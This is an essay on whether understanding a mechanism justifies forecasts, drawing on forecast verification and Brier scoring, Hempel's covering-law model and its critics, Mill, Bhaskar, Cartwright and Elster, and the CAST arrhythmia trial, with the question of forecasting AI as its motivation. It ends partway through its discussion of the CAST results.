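# Explaining versus Forecasting: Does Understanding How AI Works Justify Predictions About Its Future?

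## How do explaining and forecasting differ?

Explaining why something happens and forecasting when it will happen are separate abilities, and a science can have either without the other. Seismologists know that earthquakes happen because the plates of the Earth's outer shell press against each other, building up strain along the faults between them until a fault slips, but they cannot say when an earthquake will happen. The United States Geological Survey states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

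Babylonian astronomers could forecast lunar eclipses without relying on an explanation of them. By about 575 BC, as Brack-Bernsen and Steele show in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy* (2005), they could list in advance the months in which a lunar eclipse was possible. They used a cycle of 223 lunar months containing 38 such months, 33 of which came six months after the previous one and five of which came five months after. The method required counting and good records, but it did not require knowing that the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses.

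Meteorologists, economists and doctors have all had to ask how far understanding the way something works justifies predicting what it will do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question, since many of them both understand the systems they build and forecast where those systems are heading.

### Explanation, mechanism and expertise

An explanation is a correct account of why and how something happens. In much recent philosophy of science, explaining something means describing its mechanism, but philosophers' definitions of "mechanism" differ more than they seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition was arguably the first. He defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts interacting according to direct causal laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking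 About Mechanisms* (2000), instead defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. Glennan later settled on a less demanding definition, which Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) adopt in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. It requires only that the parts, with their organised activities and interactions, be responsible for the phenomenon.

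Whether knowing a mechanism helps with forecasting depends partly on how we define "mechanism". If a mechanism must by definition produce regular changes, then anyone who knows it already knows something about what will happen next time. If it only has to be responsible for the phenomenon, it might operate once, or operate differently each time because something outside interferes. The second definition is the better starting point because it leaves open whether understanding a mechanism justifies forecasts. On this definition, a mechanism is the parts, activities and causal links that produce a phenomenon.

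A forecast is a statement, made before anybody knows the outcome, about what will happen or how probable it is. People can forecast well from things that explain nothing. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a barometer, whose reading helps predict the weather but does not cause it, so changing the reading would not change the weather. They also quote the philosopher Carl Craver on two sticks with logarithmic scales (a slide rule), which multiply quite well although most people do not multiply that way. A model's correct output is therefore weak evidence about how the real system produces the same output.

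A recent and much larger case is Centaur, a language model that its makers trained further on the recorded choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that it outperformed the best specialised model for every task. They deny that it is on the way to a theory of the mind, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. They point out that any serious theory of memory rules out memories of events becoming more available as time passes, whereas Centaur could learn to reproduce data like that as readily as the real data. Orr and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since they favour a rival programme that builds explicit models of mental processes, but this complaint concerns how Centaur works and does not depend on whose models are better. The experiments had also already taken place, and predicting recorded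 choices is a lesser achievement than forecasting new ones.

Explanatory expertise is the ability to say correctly why and how things in a domain happen. Predictive expertise is the ability to forecast a domain better than a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". The comparison with a baseline matters because many accurate forecasts are easy to make. For example, a child who has noticed that the sun rose today can predict that it will rise tomorrow as correctly as an astronomer can.

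### When knowledge licenses a forecast

Knowledge justifies a forecast when it gives good reason, before the outcome is known, to expect the forecast to beat a baseline. Someone who correctly predicts the day of an earthquake from a dream has made a true but unjustified forecast, and a careful forecaster with excellent reasons will sometimes be wrong.

Understanding a system can also justify some forecasts about it but not other, closely related ones. Seismologists know enough to calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years, but not enough to name a date. So it makes little sense to ask whether a field "can predict" without specifying the forecast, the period and the baseline.

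One good reason to trust a forecast is that past forecasts of the same sort have beaten the baseline and conditions have not changed much. The barometer has this kind of support. Another is an understanding of the mechanism, which might tell us what will happen even in a situation that has no record. Zhao and colleagues rely on this difference. They argue that when a model has no plausible mechanism behind it, its output usually deserves trust only as far as somebody can check it against observed outcomes. For an intervention that nobody has tried, the mechanism gives people a basis for judging the model's answer. This is a reasonable account of why one would want a mechanism, but it does not show that having one is enough, because a person may know a mechanism well and still not know how strongly it will act or what else will act at the same time.

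### Four things a forecast can state

A forecast may predict a particular event. Babylonian records often gave the time at which an eclipse would begin, and for lunar eclipses they were typically off by about an hour. The USGS similarly requires an earthquake prediction to give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. Such a forecast is easy to check if the forecaster decides in advance how much error to allow.

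A forecast may state only a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Neither rain nor a dry day would refute it, so only a series of such forecasts can show whether the forecaster has any skill.

A conditional forecast has the form "if A, then B". An engineer may say that if a dam fails while the reservoir is full, water will reach the town within an hour. She can be right without knowing whether the dam will fail, and if it holds, nobody tests her forecast directly. Many forecasts based on an understanding of causes have this form, and listeners easily forget the condition, particularly when it sounds likely.

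The fourth type is a pattern, meaning the kind of outcome a system will show without the particulars. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this "pattern prediction". *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, contains a good example, though it does not use Hayek's term. A detailed weather model forecasts isolated thunderstorms over a region, and thunderstorms do develop there, but in different spots. Most standard measures would give the forecast a poor mark because the locations were wrong, yet it got the pattern right and could be very valuable to somebody preparing a public weather bulletin. A predicted pattern can be so vague that any outcome fits it, but this forecast would have been wrong if no storms had developed.

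### How to score a forecast

Counting correct answers is an obvious way to judge forecasts, but it is misleading. *Forecast verification* gives the example of an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which the forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. That is less impressive than it sounds because rain fell on only 105 days, so someone who predicted "dry" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%.

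Forecast skill is the improvement over a baseline, as a share of the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. A perfect forecaster would have got 105 more days right than the "always dry" rule, and the real one got 44 more right, so the skill is 44/105, or about 0.42. Measured against random guessing, the same forecasts have a skill of 0.61. Both figures are correct, so a skill figure can't be interpreted without knowing its baseline. According to the guide, chance is usually a poor baseline in meteorology, and it is better to use either the long-run average or persistence, the rule that conditions stay as they are.

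The first thing to check in probability forecasts is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau compared 85 rain forecasts with what followed. Rain came 7% of the time when the stated probability was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. Rain was more common when the forecasts gave it a higher probability, but the highest forecasts were far too confident.

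Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, because anyone who knows how often it rains can be calibrated by forecasting that frequency every day. Brier's paper proposed a score that measures more than calibration. The version now in common use is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

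Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day has a squared error of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each wet day and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on each dry day. The Brier score is the average squared error, (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21. A second forecaster, who gives 80% on the wet days and 10% on the dry days, has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.01 and a Brier score of (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.01)/10 = 0.019. The second forecaster's skill relative to the first is 1 − 0.019/0.21, or about 0.91.

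| Forecast | Error on a wet day | Error on a dry day | Brier score | Skill against "always 30%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Always 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| 80% on wet days, 10% on dry days | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.91 |

In this example, the forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The forecaster who says 80% or 10% is miscalibrated, since it rained every time she said 80% and never when she said 10%. She still gets the better score because she told the wet days from the dry ones, an ability meteorologists call resolution. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals the calibration error minus the resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the weather was to begin with. That gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.019 −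 0.21 + 0.21 for the second, whose remaining error comes entirely from excess caution.

Real forecasters do less well. Brier's own illustration also used ten forecasts and three wet days, but the forecasts were real. He added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every score. On that scale the forecaster scored 0.19 and always saying 30% scored 0.42, which gives a skill of about 0.55. Brier also noted a complication missing from the simplified example: nobody knows beforehand that three days in ten will be wet. Someone working from climate records might have said 20% every time and scored 0.44, so a fair baseline is a rule that someone could have followed at the time.

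Brier's larger worry was that scoring tempts forecasters to state something other than what they believe in order to improve their scores. His score, where lower is better, removes that temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces x. Her expected score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on x, and the first is smallest when x = p, so she does best by announcing what she believes. If she believes 30% but says 0% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.30 instead of the 0.21 she would expect by saying 30%.

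Forecasts of rare events can score well without any skill. If something happens on one day in a thousand, a forecaster who always says "never" gets a Brier score of 0.001, where 0 is perfect, without knowing anything about the event. Measuring skill against the baseline corrects for this, but for rare events the measure needs a very large sample to become stable. Ten days are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a forecaster. If an event can happen only once, there is no series of outcomes to score, so trusting the forecast requires some other justification.

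### The question about AI

Researchers know how to build and train neural networks, the programs behind today's leading AI systems. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Training changes the numbers step by step until the outputs on many examples come close to the desired ones. Engineers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, and they can read every number in the result, but they understand much less about how those numbers together produce a particular answer. Zhao and colleagues observe that machine learning has mostly judged its networks by how well they perform. Researchers disagree about which forecasts this knowledge justifies. The forecasts include what a larger network will be able to do, how a trained network will behave in circumstances unlike its training, and what will happen to a society that hands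 such networks important decisions. Some think the people who build the systems are best placed to make these forecasts. Others compare the builders to seismologists, who can study a fault but cannot say when an earthquake will happen. Some would rather trust a trend line that nobody can explain.

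## Must a good explanation have been able to predict the event?

In the 1950s many philosophers of science thought that explaining an event and predicting it took the same reasoning, and differed only in whether the event had already happened. If they were right, anyone who can fully explain an event could also have predicted it, given the relevant facts beforehand. Seismologists can explain earthquakes but not predict them, so on this view their explanations are incomplete.

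Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and facts about the starting conditions, and whose conclusion is a description of the event. They required that the description follow logically from the premises, that the argument depend on at least one law, and that the premises be true and testable by observation or experiment. Philosophers call this the covering-law model, because a law "covers" the event.

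The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), illustrates the model with a cannonball. Suppose a gun on flat ground fires a ball at 100 metres per second and at an angle of 45°. Its upward and forward speeds are both 100 × sin 45°, or about 70.7 metres per second. By Newton's laws, and ignoring air resistance, the ball keeps its forward speed while gravity changes its vertical speed by 9.8 metres per second every second. It spends 2 × 70.7/9.8 ≈ 14.4 seconds in the air and lands about 1,020 metres away. A gunner can use this calculation before firing to predict where the ball will land, and someone who later finds the ball can use it to explain why it landed there.

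Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises early enough could have used them to predict the event. By that standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. They also thought explanations were worth having because they let us predict events and so, to some extent, control them.

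Even in the best cases, though, a forecaster has to assume that nothing will interfere, whereas someone explaining a past event can check whether anything did. Hempel pointed out in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that astronomers cannot predict the planets' positions from the laws of motion and the planets' present positions alone. They also have to assume that nothing unexpected will happen, such as a comet hitting Mars. That assumption is nearly always safe in the solar system, but for a system open to many outside influences it may be the weakest premise in the argument.

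The philosopher Wesley Salmon recalls in *The Second Decade (1958-67)* that philosophers published little criticism of the covering-law model until about 1958, and then a great deal. Much of it concerned the symmetry thesis, the claim that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. In 1965 Hempel divided the thesis into two claims: every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, and every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. He defended only the first.

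### Can every prediction serve as an explanation?

Suppose a storm always follows a sharp fall in the barometer reading. That law and today's fall entail a storm, so the argument has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. But it doesn't explain the storm, because a fall in air pressure causes both the storm and the change in the reading.

Sylvain Bromberger, another philosopher, made a related point with a flagpole. Say the pole is 12 metres tall, the sun is about 37° above the horizon, and the shadow is 16 metres long. Because light travels in straight lines, we can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and this calculation explains why the shadow is 16 metres long. We can use the same law to calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 12 metres tall, because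 it doesn't cause the pole's height. Calculating the height of a standing pole is not a forecast, but it counts as a prediction on Salmon's reading of the symmetry thesis, which includes any inference from the known to the unknown.

Bas van Fraassen answered that a shadow can explain a tower's height if somebody built the tower to cast a shadow of a certain length. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, accepts the example but argues that the builder's plan, not the shadow, explains the height. The shadow is relevant only because the builder was thinking about it, and calculating the height from the angle of the sun still explains nothing.

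People have also made good predictions without a law that explains the outcome. Israel Scheffler, who raised this objection in 1957, described experimenters who find that electrical resistance rises with temperature in every piece of metal they test. They can reasonably predict that it will rise in the next piece, but their results do not explain why. Hempel replied that, on some theories of statistics, such predictions tacitly rely on a general law about how the samples were drawn, and he left the matter open.

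Hempel was more cautious than he needed to be about whether people can predict what they cannot explain. Long before Newton, sailors forecast the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing what connected them. Hempel quotes a character in one of Galileo's dialogues who says that gunners already knew from experience that a gun shoots farthest at 45°, but that understanding why is worth far more. It is hard to deny that the gunners could predict something they could not explain.

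### Could every explanation have served as a prediction?

The claim that a good explanation must have been able to predict the event matters to someone who hopes to forecast from an understanding of a mechanism. The philosopher Michael Scriven, its most persistent critic, used the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis, in 1959. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but according to Salmon only about 25% of them do. A doctor should therefore expect a patient with untreated syphilis not to develop it. If the patient does, Scriven argued, the syphilis explains the paresis, although nobody could have predicted it.

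Nicholas Rescher had raised a more general doubt in 1958, suggesting that the universe may not have the kind of laws that would make explanation and prediction symmetrical. A three-state toy system that Hempel describes for another purpose shows what this could mean. States 1 and 2 always lead to state 3, and state 3 leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. If we find the system in state 1, we can be certain that it was in state 3 a moment ago, but nobody could have predicted from state 3 which state would come next. Similarly, we can trace paresis back to untreated syphilis with certainty, but we cannot predict which people with untreated syphilis will develop paresis.

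Scriven also argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains but does not predict. The same year, Norwood Russell Hanson argued that physicists can completely explain a radioactive atom's emission of a particle once it has happened, but that quantum theory rules out predicting it. Scheffler added that an explanation has to be true to be acceptable, whereas a prediction does not. He was right about how we use the words, but this doesn't show that there are good explanations nobody could have used to predict the event.

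Hempel answered most of these critics in 1965. He denied that untreated syphilis explains paresis by itself. If it did, buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes, since only people with tickets can win. He thought a fuller explanation of such an illness would include a fact we learn only from the outcome. For example, strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer but not others. When someone exposed to it gets cancer, we infer that he was sensitive to radiation, and his sensitivity and the exposure explain the cancer. Nobody could have predicted the cancer, because it was the only evidence of the sensitivity. But if someone invented a separate test for sensitivity, we could use the same argument to predict the cancer.

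Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing", and they are common. Scriven gave the example of a man who kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy. Others may have known that he was jealous, but only the killing showed that he was jealous enough to kill. Engineers may likewise conclude that metal fatigue brought down a bridge because they have ruled out an excessive load and outside damage. They know that the fatigue was severe enough only because the bridge collapsed. Hempel replied that, under the symmetry thesis, one could have predicted the event if one had known the premises, even if nobody could have known them beforehand.

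This reply is logically sound. In a covering-law explanation the event follows from the premises, so anyone who had the premises could have predicted it, and Salmon agrees that a counterexample seems impossible. But the reply assumes we have information that, in these cases, we get only when the event happens. An investigator who correctly blames metal fatigue for one collapse still can't say which bridge will fall next unless she can measure fatigue in bridges that are still standing. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether anyone can establish the premises before the event.

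Hempel replied to the argument about evolution that people confuse the history of life with the theory of natural selection. The history includes the appearance and later extinction of the dinosaurs, but it does not explain why they died out. The theory could help to explain the extinction only in combination with many facts about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Someone who knew all those facts beforehand could have stated a probability that the dinosaurs would die out. Hempel thus conceded that evolutionary theory explains particular events less completely than people tend to think.

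Hempel's answer to Hanson was similar. The laws of radioactive decay assign an emission the same probability before and after it happens. Physicists who include the fact that the emission occurred among their premises give a circular explanation, and those who leave it out can derive only the probability. Hempel also referred readers to Adolf Grünbaum, who had defended the symmetry thesis at length in 1963. Grünbaum argued that we are often surer of the past than of the future because the past leaves records, and that critics had mistaken this for a difference in what the laws allow us to infer.

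Hempel also accepted explanations that make an event very probable instead of certain. For example, a patient recovered from a streptococcal infection because he received penicillin, and most patients who receive it recover. New information can undermine such an explanation. If the patient has a strain of the bacterium that resists penicillin, his chance of recovery is low, even though most patients recover. A valid deduction doesn't have this problem, since adding a premise never undoes its conclusion. Hempel therefore required the explanation to use the most specific relevant group to which the patient is known to belong. A forecaster should do the same, but she may not know that the patient has the resistant strain.

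### Explaining unlikely events

Hempel's replies all rest on the principle that an explanation must show that the event was to be expected. Salmon (1971) rejected this principle in *Statistical Explanation*. He first argued that it allows bad explanations. For example, John Jones took vitamin C for his cold, and almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so his recovery was to be expected. But the vitamin C doesn't explain his recovery, because almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Similarly, a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills will certainly not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

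According to Salmon, these cases lack relevance. A fact helps to explain an event only if it changes the event's probability. The barometer seems to pass this test, since storms are more common on days when it falls. Salmon answered that the barometer stops being relevant once we know the air pressure. Some invented figures for 1,000 days illustrate this.

| Days | Number | Days with a storm | Chance of a storm |
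|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |
| Barometer falls | 110 | 55 | 50% |
| Air pressure falls across the region | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both | 90 | 54 | 60% |

On its own, a falling barometer raises the chance of a storm from 10.5% to 50%. Once we know that the air pressure has fallen, the chance is 60% whatever the barometer does. But if we know only that the barometer has fallen, learning that the air pressure has fallen too raises the chance from 50% to 60%, because barometers sometimes malfunction. Salmon says that the air pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, and that a fact that is screened off no longer explains anything. The barometer may still be useful for forecasting when we have no other information.

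Salmon also dropped the requirement that the probability be high. Untreated syphilis explains paresis because it raises the probability from nearly zero to something considerably higher, even though paresis remains unlikely. This explanation may be only partial, since doctors may eventually find out what separates the patients who develop paresis from those who do not. Salmon thought this might well be true in medicine, but he didn't think every such explanation had to be incomplete. Suppose one atom in an alloy of uranium-238 and stable lead decays during a particular minute. It is relevant that the atom was uranium, because a stable lead atom would not have decayed. Yet uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so the chance that a given atom decays in a given minute is only about 3 in 10 million billion. According to the best physical theory, no further fact about the atom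 would give a more accurate probability.

If Salmon is right, Scriven's example does less damage to forecasting than it first seems. Knowing that a patient has untreated syphilis does not justify predicting that the patient will develop paresis, but it does justify a probability. Suppose doctors follow a large group of patients with untreated syphilis, and a quarter of them develop paresis. A forecaster who always says "no paresis" is right three times out of four and gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who always says "25%" gets 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19, which is a skill score of 0.25 relative to the first forecaster. In the uranium example, nobody can say which atom will decay next, but physicists can forecast very accurately that about 740,000 of the atoms in a gram of uranium-238 will decay in the next minute.

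These forecasts depend on numbers, however. A doctor who knew only that syphilis causes paresis in some people could explain a case after it occurred, at least on Salmon's account, but would not know whether to tell the next patient the risk was 2% or 90%. That figure comes from counting earlier patients.

### Explanations that lead to tests

By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis. Douglas thinks they were right to do so, because the thesis is too strict in requiring an explanation to predict the very event it explains. But she thinks they then neglected prediction altogether. She notes that when Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out the paragraph saying that explanations owe their importance to their predictive force. On her account, a scientific explanation has to help people make new, testable predictions, but these need not be about the event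 it explains.

A case that Hempel describes fits her account well. To explain why a pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet, Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe and can balance only that much water. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so if he was right, the air should hold up a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet high. The experiment confirmed this. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it, and Pascal's brother-in-law found that it was when he carried a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme. Someone who knew only that pumps fail at 34 feet would have had no reason to expect either result.

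Douglas contrasts explanations like Torricelli's with Rudyard Kipling's stories of how the leopard got its spots or the elephant its trunk, which are causal but yield no successful predictions. She distrusts explanations like Kipling's for two reasons. Feeling that we understand something is poor evidence that we do, since, as the philosopher J. D. Trout argued, the feeling may come from overconfidence and hindsight. Drawing on Peter Lipton, she adds that someone who already knows the outcome can adjust a theory to fit it, which is impossible when predicting an unknown outcome.

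A possible objection comes from sciences that study single events in the distant past. Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, argues that researchers in these fields often accept hypotheses without any successful prediction, and seldom reject them because a prediction fails. Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained 30 times as much iridium as the limestone around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in many asteroids and comets. Researchers also found quartz in the clay with a pattern of fractures known only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. According to Cleland, most scientists accepted that a huge meteorite had struck the Earth because this explained the evidence better than volcanic eruptions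 did. Failing to find the crater would not have changed their minds, since it could have been on sea floor that has since disappeared.

The disagreement with Douglas is smaller than it looks, because she counts a claim about undiscovered evidence as a prediction even when the evidence is millions of years old. In her sense, geologists tested a prediction when they examined clay of the same age from around the world and found the extra iridium there too. Cleland argues persuasively that such predictions are often too vague to settle an argument by themselves. Douglas's requirement may be too strict if it means that scientists must predict successfully before they accept an explanation. It is more reasonable if it means that an explanation must give them something to look for.

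An explanation can pass such tests without making anyone a good forecaster. The evidence that an impact killed the dinosaurs is strong, but it does not help anyone calculate when the next large meteorite will arrive. This is not a defect in the explanation of that one event. A geologist who went further and claimed that impacts of that size always cause mass extinctions would have to expect signs of an extinction at the date of every crater that large. If she could not name any finding that would count against her claim, we would have little reason to believe it.

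## Can a known mechanism fail to support a forecast?

Someone who knows a cause before it acts may still be unable to forecast the outcome, because other causes also affect the result. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of a rising balloon in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844). He thought the law of falling bodies should say that all heavy bodies tend to fall, rather than that they all do fall. The balloon tends to fall too, but the air pushes it up more strongly than gravity pulls it down. The air also slows a falling stone, so the balloon is no more an exception to the law than the stone is.

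A tendency is what a cause contributes to an outcome, and other causes may cancel or hide that contribution. Mill thought that people who generalise wrongly have usually claimed a result when they should have claimed only a tendency toward it.

Mill thought economics was a science of tendencies. Economists of his time worked out what people would do if they wanted only wealth, leisure and immediate pleasures. Their conclusions were true "in the abstract", and anyone applying them to a real country had to allow for the motives and circumstances the economists had left out, which Mill called disturbing causes. He compared the pure theorist to a geographer who can tell a navigator the latitude and longitude of every place, but not where his ship is.

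Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), wrote that social science cannot make "positive predictions". Mathematicians cannot calculate exactly how three bodies move under each other's gravity, so he saw little hope of calculating the result of a thousand conflicting tendencies in a society. Yet he thought knowing the tendencies was useful, because a government that doesn't know exactly what will happen can still encourage conditions that tend to do good and guard against those that tend to do harm.

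### Open and closed systems

The philosopher Roy Bhaskar based a general account of science on tendencies in *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), the founding text of critical realism. He started from the fact that scientists need experiments. A feather and a coin fall side by side in a glass tube with the air pumped out, but in an ordinary room the coin drops and the feather drifts. Pumping out the air creates what Bhaskar calls a closed system, in which one mechanism operates without interference. An open system's behaviour depends on outside causes that nobody controls or has fully listed.

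As Bhaskar told Buch-Hansen (2005), experimenters assume that the law they identify also operates outside the experiment. But feathers do not fall regularly outside an evacuated tube. Bhaskar concluded that a causal law must describe how a mechanism tends to act, whether or not the usual result appears. A statement that one kind of event always follows another, which is roughly what Hempel's account requires, is not enough.

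Ehrbar's *Annotations to Bhaskar's Possibility of Naturalism* reprints the chapter in which Bhaskar applied this to the social sciences. Social scientists never get a decisive test, because nobody can close off a society as an experimenter closes off a tube. Bhaskar inferred that they must judge theories by how well they explain events, not by how well they predict them. A good theory should be able to explain a new development without strain once it has happened, even if nobody could have used the theory to predict it.

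The economist Tony Lawson extended the argument to his own field in *Economics and Reality* (1997). He objected that economists' mathematical models usually take the form "whenever this happens, that happens". This form suits a closed system, he argued, but an economy is open. He thought this explained why economists forecast badly, and he wanted them to look for the structures and mechanisms behind events instead.

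Bhaskar and Lawson are right that a mechanism does not guarantee a regular result, but they are too quick to infer that open systems are unpredictable. The solar system is open too, as Hempel's comet shows, and astronomers still forecast eclipses centuries ahead. Whether an open system can be forecast depends on how strong the outside causes are compared with the ones the forecaster knows about.

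### The banknote in the square

In *Fundamentalism vs. the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright takes an example from Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a thousand-dollar note across St Stephen's Square in Vienna. No physicist can predict where the note will land, although Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, should make this possible. According to *Can philosophy enlighten climate science* (2013), a Klimazwiebel blog post that quotes a doctoral thesis on the example, Cartwright concludes that Newton's law does not apply to the note because scientific laws apply only in models.

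A rough calculation shows why the note is so much harder to forecast than a steel ball. An American banknote weighs about a gram, so gravity pulls on it with a force of about 0.01 newtons. A wind of 3 metres per second pushes on it with about 0.07 newtons when it faces the wind squarely, but only about 0.001 newtons when it is edge-on. As the note tumbles, the wind's force on it varies from about seven times its weight to about a tenth of it. Each change also moves the note into air that may be blowing differently. A steel ball five centimetres across weighs about 5 newtons. If it falls ten metres in the same wind, a forecast that ignores the wind will be wrong about where it lands by about two centimetres.

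The philosopher Carl Hoefer argues in *For Fundamentalism* that universal laws cover all physical events. On his view, Newton's law governs the note as well as the ball, and physicists merely find the note too hard to calculate. Paul Dirac took a similar view of chemistry in 1929, in a passage quoted in LSE's *Reduction to the Fundamental*. He wrote that physicists already knew all the laws behind chemistry, but that applying them exactly led to equations too complicated to solve. The dispute makes no difference to forecasting the note today, but Hoefer's view gives more reason to hope that better measurements and faster computers will eventually help.

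Cartwright replaces universal laws with capacities, which are stable powers to produce certain effects. Magnets, for example, have the capacity to attract pins. In *How the laws of physics still lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she says that we have no exact law or model for predicting whether a magnet will retrieve a particular pin. It is still worth fetching a magnet if that isn't too costly, and sometimes it works. Mill saw much the same use in tendencies.

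Capacities produce regular behaviour when something holds the parts in a stable arrangement and keeps interference out. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, call such an arrangement a "nomological machine", and one of their examples is a toilet cistern. People who have no idea what is inside a cistern can reliably forecast that pressing the lever will flush it if it is full and working, because they recognise a cistern and know roughly what would damage it. Their forecast depends on the engineer having closed the system to interference.

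### Mechanisms that explain but do not predict

The social theorist Jon Elster made unpredictability part of the definition of a mechanism. In *A plea for mechanisms* (1998), he defined mechanisms, roughly, as common and easily recognised causal patterns whose triggers we generally do not know or whose consequences we cannot determine. "They allow us to explain but not to predict," he wrote. In an example he took from the psychiatrist George Vaillant, for every child who becomes an alcoholic in response to an alcoholic home, perhaps another avoids alcohol for the same reason. We cannot tell in advance how a child will respond, but if the child grows up to be an alcoholic or a teetotaller, we may suspect we know why.

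Persson (2012) explains in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts* that the definition covers two kinds of ignorance. With the alcoholics' children, one of two opposite mechanisms operates and we don't know which. In other cases both operate and we don't know which is stronger. For example, swimming lessons lower people's risk of drowning by making them better swimmers, but they also make people more confident, which may lead them to swim further out. Elster uses this to make sense of the proverb that the best swimmers drown. Elster also borrows an example from Cartwright, who planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm. Camellias grow well in rich soil, but heat harms their roots. If some of the plants thrive and others die, she can explain both results, although she had no law for what happens to camellias in soil that is both rich and hot.

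Elster's "not to predict" is too strong if it includes forecasts of probabilities. Doctors who had followed enough alcoholics' children could estimate the probability that the next child will become an alcoholic, as they can for paresis in people with untreated syphilis. Someone who knows that both mechanisms exist could also forecast that these children will include unusually many alcoholics and teetotallers, even if on average they drink as much as anyone else.

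The philosopher Johannes Persson objects on different grounds that, under Elster's definition, learning more can leave us able to explain less. Suppose researchers find out exactly when children in one town copy their parents' drinking and when they reject it. The trigger is now known, so what they have found is no longer a mechanism in Elster's sense. Elster says that a law then replaces the mechanism. But if the finding holds only in that town, it isn't a law, and by Elster's standards the researchers have lost their explanation.

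Persson is right that this cannot be correct. The fault is in a definition that depends on our ignorance. Glennan's later definition avoids it by requiring only that a mechanism be responsible for the phenomenon. On that definition, the researchers have learned more about the mechanism and can also forecast better, at least in that town. Forecasting elsewhere is riskier. Persson cites a 1982 study of six Asian economies in which K. G. Saini found that a model explaining inflation by the growth of the money supply worked in Sri Lanka but was "totally inadequate" in South Korea.

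### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced many premature beats. They also had drugs that suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its Veeva registry entry, a pilot study of 500 patients was encouraging but too small to measure any effect on deaths. The full trial began enrolling patients at 27 clinical centres in June 1987.

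*Preliminary report* (1989) describes the trial's design. The investigators recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first tried three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, on these patients, and in 1,727 of them (75%) one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Only those 1,727 entered the main part of the trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

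After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives final totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the result especially surprising because these patients started with only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat.

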